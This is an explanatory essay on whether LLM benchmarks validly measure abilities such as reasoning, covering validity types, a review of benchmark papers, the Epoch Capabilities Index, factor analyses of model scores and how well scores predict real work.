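Number sequences look like a test of reasoning. Psychologists call this face validity, and it is weak evidence that a test measures what it is meant to. Content validity requires the items to cover the whole ability. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, treats sequences as only one part of reasoning, alongside drawing logical conclusions and planning several steps ahead. Adding another 5,000 sequences to a benchmark would not test those other parts. The items also have to be typical of their kind. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of AIME, which forbids calculators and therefore uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score doesn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

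A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same ability. If a set of logic puzzles ranks models very differently from the sequences, at least one of the two is a poor test of reasoning, or their makers mean different things by "reasoning". A test has discriminant validity if its results agree less closely with those of tests of other abilities. If the sequences rank models in the same order as a history quiz, the scores are not evidence of reasoning in particular.

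Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, then compared the models' rankings within and between groups. For abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, rankings often agreed as closely between groups as within them. Safety benchmarks often agreed only weakly with each other. In some cases, benchmarks with a similar design, such as the same answer format, agreed more closely than benchmarks of the same ability.

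A label can also be wrong for a single benchmark. BBQ is a set of questions meant to reveal social bias, and one of its scores is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on this score agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias tests. This is probably because answering correctly requires drawing the right inference from a short text, so a model that reasons better scores higher whether or not it is less biased. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result for a new model.

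Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a somewhat clearer difference between subjects. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories (another passage on the same page swaps the two figures). If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the model that does better on one benchmark will also do better on another about 80% of the time when the two benchmarks share a category and 75% of the time when they don't, so the category adds only a little information.

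Finally, a test has criterion validity if its scores correlate with success at something outside the test. In Freiesleben's example, a company chooses a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score. The company would need evidence that models with higher scores fill in the forms better.

### What benchmark makers report

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark makers provide evidence of this kind. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, most of them from 2020 to 2024, and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522. Then 29 experts kept the 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

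| What the paper did | Share of the 445 papers |
| --- | --- |
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others of the same kind | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The first two figures include disputed definitions and weak evidence. Experts disagree about 47.8% of the definitions, so only about 41% of the papers had a widely accepted one. A benchmark could count as having "some evidence" if its makers merely suggested that their design captures what users want. The percentages are also approximate, because agreement between two reviewers judging the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review left out benchmarks that companies publish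 without peer review.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. For the sequence benchmark, they would mean roughly this:

- Define reasoning, name the parts that the test leaves out, and measure its components separately.
- Check that models don't lose marks for something else, such as the required answer format.
- Draw the sequences from a stated range of types, so that they represent the whole range.
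- If some come from an older test, say so and compare the results with the original.
- Keep some sequences private and look for contamination.
- Report how uncertain the scores are.
- Study the wrong answers to see whether models missed the rule or just added wrongly.
- Explain why skill at sequences should matter outside the test.

They also apply the list to GSM8K and conclude that it is a generally valid test of school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised its scores. They are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning. A score can therefore be good evidence of a specific ability without being good evidence of a broader one.

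### Three accounts of validity

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what it would take to justify the broad claim. Freiesleben compares three accounts.

Denny Borsboom's 2004 causal account is the most demanding. For the sequence scores to measure reasoning, reasoning must exist inside the models, and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. A benchmark author would have to find the mechanism. Researchers have found mechanisms for narrow skills such as addition, but Freiesleben thinks they are far from finding one for reasoning.

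Under Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's inferential account, a benchmark's author has to justify the conclusions people draw from a score. If a model scores 90% on these sequences, the company with the tax forms might conclude that it would do about as well on new sequences, that it reasons well in general, or that it will make few mistakes on the forms. Each conclusion needs its own evidence, and the last also depends on what a mistake would cost. Freiesleben objects that this account offers little help in working out what reasoning is.

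Freiesleben prefers the nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. It defines an ability by its network of relations to other abilities and to tasks. A benchmark's developer has to draw up this network before writing any questions. For reasoning, Freiesleben starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory above them, and a general factor at the top. The developer then builds and checks a benchmark for each task and combines the results into a weighted reasoning score. If the network is right, that score should correlate with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

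Reasoning and emotional intelligence are quite likely to be correlated in language models, since many of the models' scores are. If so, either the tests are bad or the network is wrong, and we can't tell which from the correlations. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, considers it misguided to start with a theory of human abilities and wants to build one from the models' scores instead. Freiesleben starts with people because readers will understand the word "reasoning" as they do when it describes a person. That is a good reason to test whether the human network fits models, but it doesn't give us grounds to expect a fit.

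The inferential account is enough for a company choosing a model for tax forms, because the company needs to justify only one use of the score. Someone who claims that models can reason also needs an account of what reasoning is, and Freiesleben's approach has an advantage here because it makes predictions that can turn out to be false.

### One number for general capability

If tests of reasoning and knowledge rank models in nearly the same order, they may both measure one general capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this idea by combining 41 benchmarks into a single scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Google DeepMind funded the paper, and some of its researchers helped write it.

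The ECI treats a whole benchmark much as the Rasch model treats a single item:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three from the table of scores. In its *Methodology*, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To go from a score of 20% to 80%, a model therefore needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. Two models that have never taken the same test can still get comparable values of C, because other models' scores link the tests they took.

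Epoch sets the scale of its index by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The forum post *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. A model that gains ten points has improved, but the formula largely determines how that gain compares with a ten-point gain elsewhere on the scale.

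The formula also assumes that whoever has the higher C will tend to do better on every benchmark. This assumption fails when people and models are rated on the same scale, though it works much better for models alone. The best models far outscore non-experts on GPQA but, as of May 2026, not on SimpleBench, so no single C for people fits both results.

To see how much better, researchers use principal component analysis. It looks for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. When every pair among p benchmarks has the same correlation r, this first component captures a share of

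(1 + (p − 1)r) / p

The first principal component of 12 unrelated benchmarks captures only 8% of the variation in scores. If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.79, it captures 81%. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports a similar result for 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, on 12 benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.79, and the first component captured 79.4% of the variation. A large first component therefore mostly shows that the benchmarks correlate strongly, and adds little independent evidence for a single ability.

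The share of variation in benchmark scores that a single factor explains varies with the data. It was about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which filled in missing scores with estimates from similar models. It was 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which used 156 models and ten benchmarks, and almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026).

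*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also reports almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, which was not one of the five benchmarks. Some of the paper's correlations rest on as few as five models. If this one does, the true value could be anywhere from −0.87 to 0.89, which would make it weak evidence that the two tests measure separate abilities.

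### What one dimension leaves out

When Epoch removed the general component from its data, it found a second component of borderline statistical significance. Models score high on it if they are better at carrying out tasks on a computer, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than expected from their general capability. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". Epoch thinks the pattern reflects Anthropic's decision to concentrate on programming and similar work.

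Kearns argues more strongly against a single capability. He analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. In a standard factor analysis, which separates variation the tasks share from variation specific to each, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, and Kearns suspected that it mostly reflected size. He therefore built a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. He links the first to simple counting and reading formulas, the second to reasoning steps and a feel for meaning, such as noticing sarcasm, and the third to keeping track of changes over many steps.

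The dominant general factor seems to have depended on the assumption that scores rise in a straight line with ability. Kearns concludes instead that the factor was an illusion created by size, but his structured model also changed how it treated scores, stretching the differences near the guessing level and near the maximum. When he made only that change and left size out, the split was almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%.

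The structured model also predicted scores on a task left out of the analysis with a lower average error than an existing method. It did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Kearns has shown that one dominant factor isn't the only reasonable description of these scores, but not that the language models have three particular abilities. The tasks also all come from one multiple-choice benchmark.

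Zhu ran two tests of whether a single factor is enough to explain scores on four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with tools. The results differed. In the first test, these benchmarks did not form a factor of their own, and the usual statistical rules favoured a single factor for all 12 benchmarks. In the second, he hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Three factors predicted the hidden economic scores better than one when he used simple linear methods, with a gain of about 4% of the variation in those scores, but one factor did better when he used methods based on decision trees. The three factors also helped to predict the other eight benchmarks.

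A single number therefore loses some information, though not about a separate ability to do paid work. The ECI is a good summary for a rough comparison of a weak model with a strong one. It is much less useful for choosing between two leading models for a particular job, because their strengths may differ in ways that it averages out.

### Why scores rise together

A high correlation between two benchmarks doesn't show that they measure the same ability. Newer models tend to do better than older ones at almost everything, so a collection that mixes the two will show high correlations between any skills that have improved. Similarly, towns with many dentists tend to have many bakeries because large towns have more of both. Epoch mentions that scores on METR's time-horizon test cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5. Almost any benchmark would put those two in the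 same order.

Suppose that 12 skills have nothing in common except that release date accounts for half the variation in each. Any two of them will have a correlation of 0.5, and the first principal component will capture 54% of the total variation. That is roughly the first component's share in Epoch's data, but well below the 79.4% in Zhu's. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the main factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, so release date explains only part of that factor's dominance.

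Models released on the same day can still differ in size and in how much computing time they use, and either can affect many scores at once. In Kearns's study, controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Developers also train on much of the same internet text, copy each other's methods, and aim for high scores on the same tests. Google's announcement of Gemini 3 listed results on 19 benchmarks, and a company that reports that many has reason to work on all of them, even if progress on one doesn't improve its scores on the others.

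Epoch describes two possible worlds that would produce similar tables of scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, and developers can improve models only by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and developers invest in each one separately. Epoch sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's investment in programming didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

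The difference matters for tasks that nobody has trained a model to do. In the deep world, models should get better at these tasks as their ECI rises, while in the contingent world, they would improve only once somebody invested in the tasks. One could test this with an unusual benchmark that no developer has worked on, but Epoch points out that outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model whose training data are secret.

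Because researchers choose what to train the model on, training experiments can show how far an improvement spreads, which a table of correlations can't. In experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, training on one programming benchmark improved results on another, but training on stories did not clearly improve results on detective puzzles. The results so far fall somewhere between the two worlds Epoch describes.

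### Predicting success at real work

For most users, whether a score predicts how well the model will do their work matters more than whether it reflects one ability or five. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) also calls for incremental validity, which means that a benchmark should predict something that a measure of general capability doesn't. If the company with the tax forms could choose a model just as well by ECI, the sequence benchmark would add nothing, even if its scores closely matched the quality of the forms.

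To check both, the company could have 20 models fill in the same few hundred old tax forms and count the mistakes. It would then see whether models with higher sequence scores made fewer mistakes, and whether this still held among models with a similar ECI. According to *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, relatively little is known about how academic scores relate to practical usefulness. One reason, according to Bean and colleagues, is that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

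The available evidence is mostly indirect. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) compares models' results on ARC-AGI with their results on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Models that did better on ARC-AGI did not necessarily do better on LMArena, or on tasks such as extracting names from a text. This is a good reason not to treat puzzle scores as a measure of general usefulness. But LMArena votes don't measure how well a model does work either, since people may prefer an answer that is pleasant to read, and ARC-AGI was not designed to predict those votes.

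Zhu's economic benchmarks come closer to real work. One of them, GDPval, imitates the tasks of paid professionals, and other benchmarks predict its scores fairly well. Zhu also describes a study by Wan and colleagues, in which tests built around particular occupations predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did in most comparisons. However, that study covered only ten models, and GDPval is itself a benchmark. Neither study measured whether models saved time in a workplace or how often somebody had to correct their work.

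Even a benchmark that predicts real work well across all models may be of little help with the choice a company actually faces. Suppose sequence scores have a correlation of r = 0.8 with the quality of tax forms across several years of models. The company considers only the best current ones, whose scores are spread over a third of the full range (u = 1/3). If the relation is otherwise the same, the correlation on this shortlist is

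ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

or about 0.41. Across all models, the one with the higher score would be better at the forms about 80% of the time. On the shortlist, this falls to about 63%, so the company would do better to try the models on its own forms.
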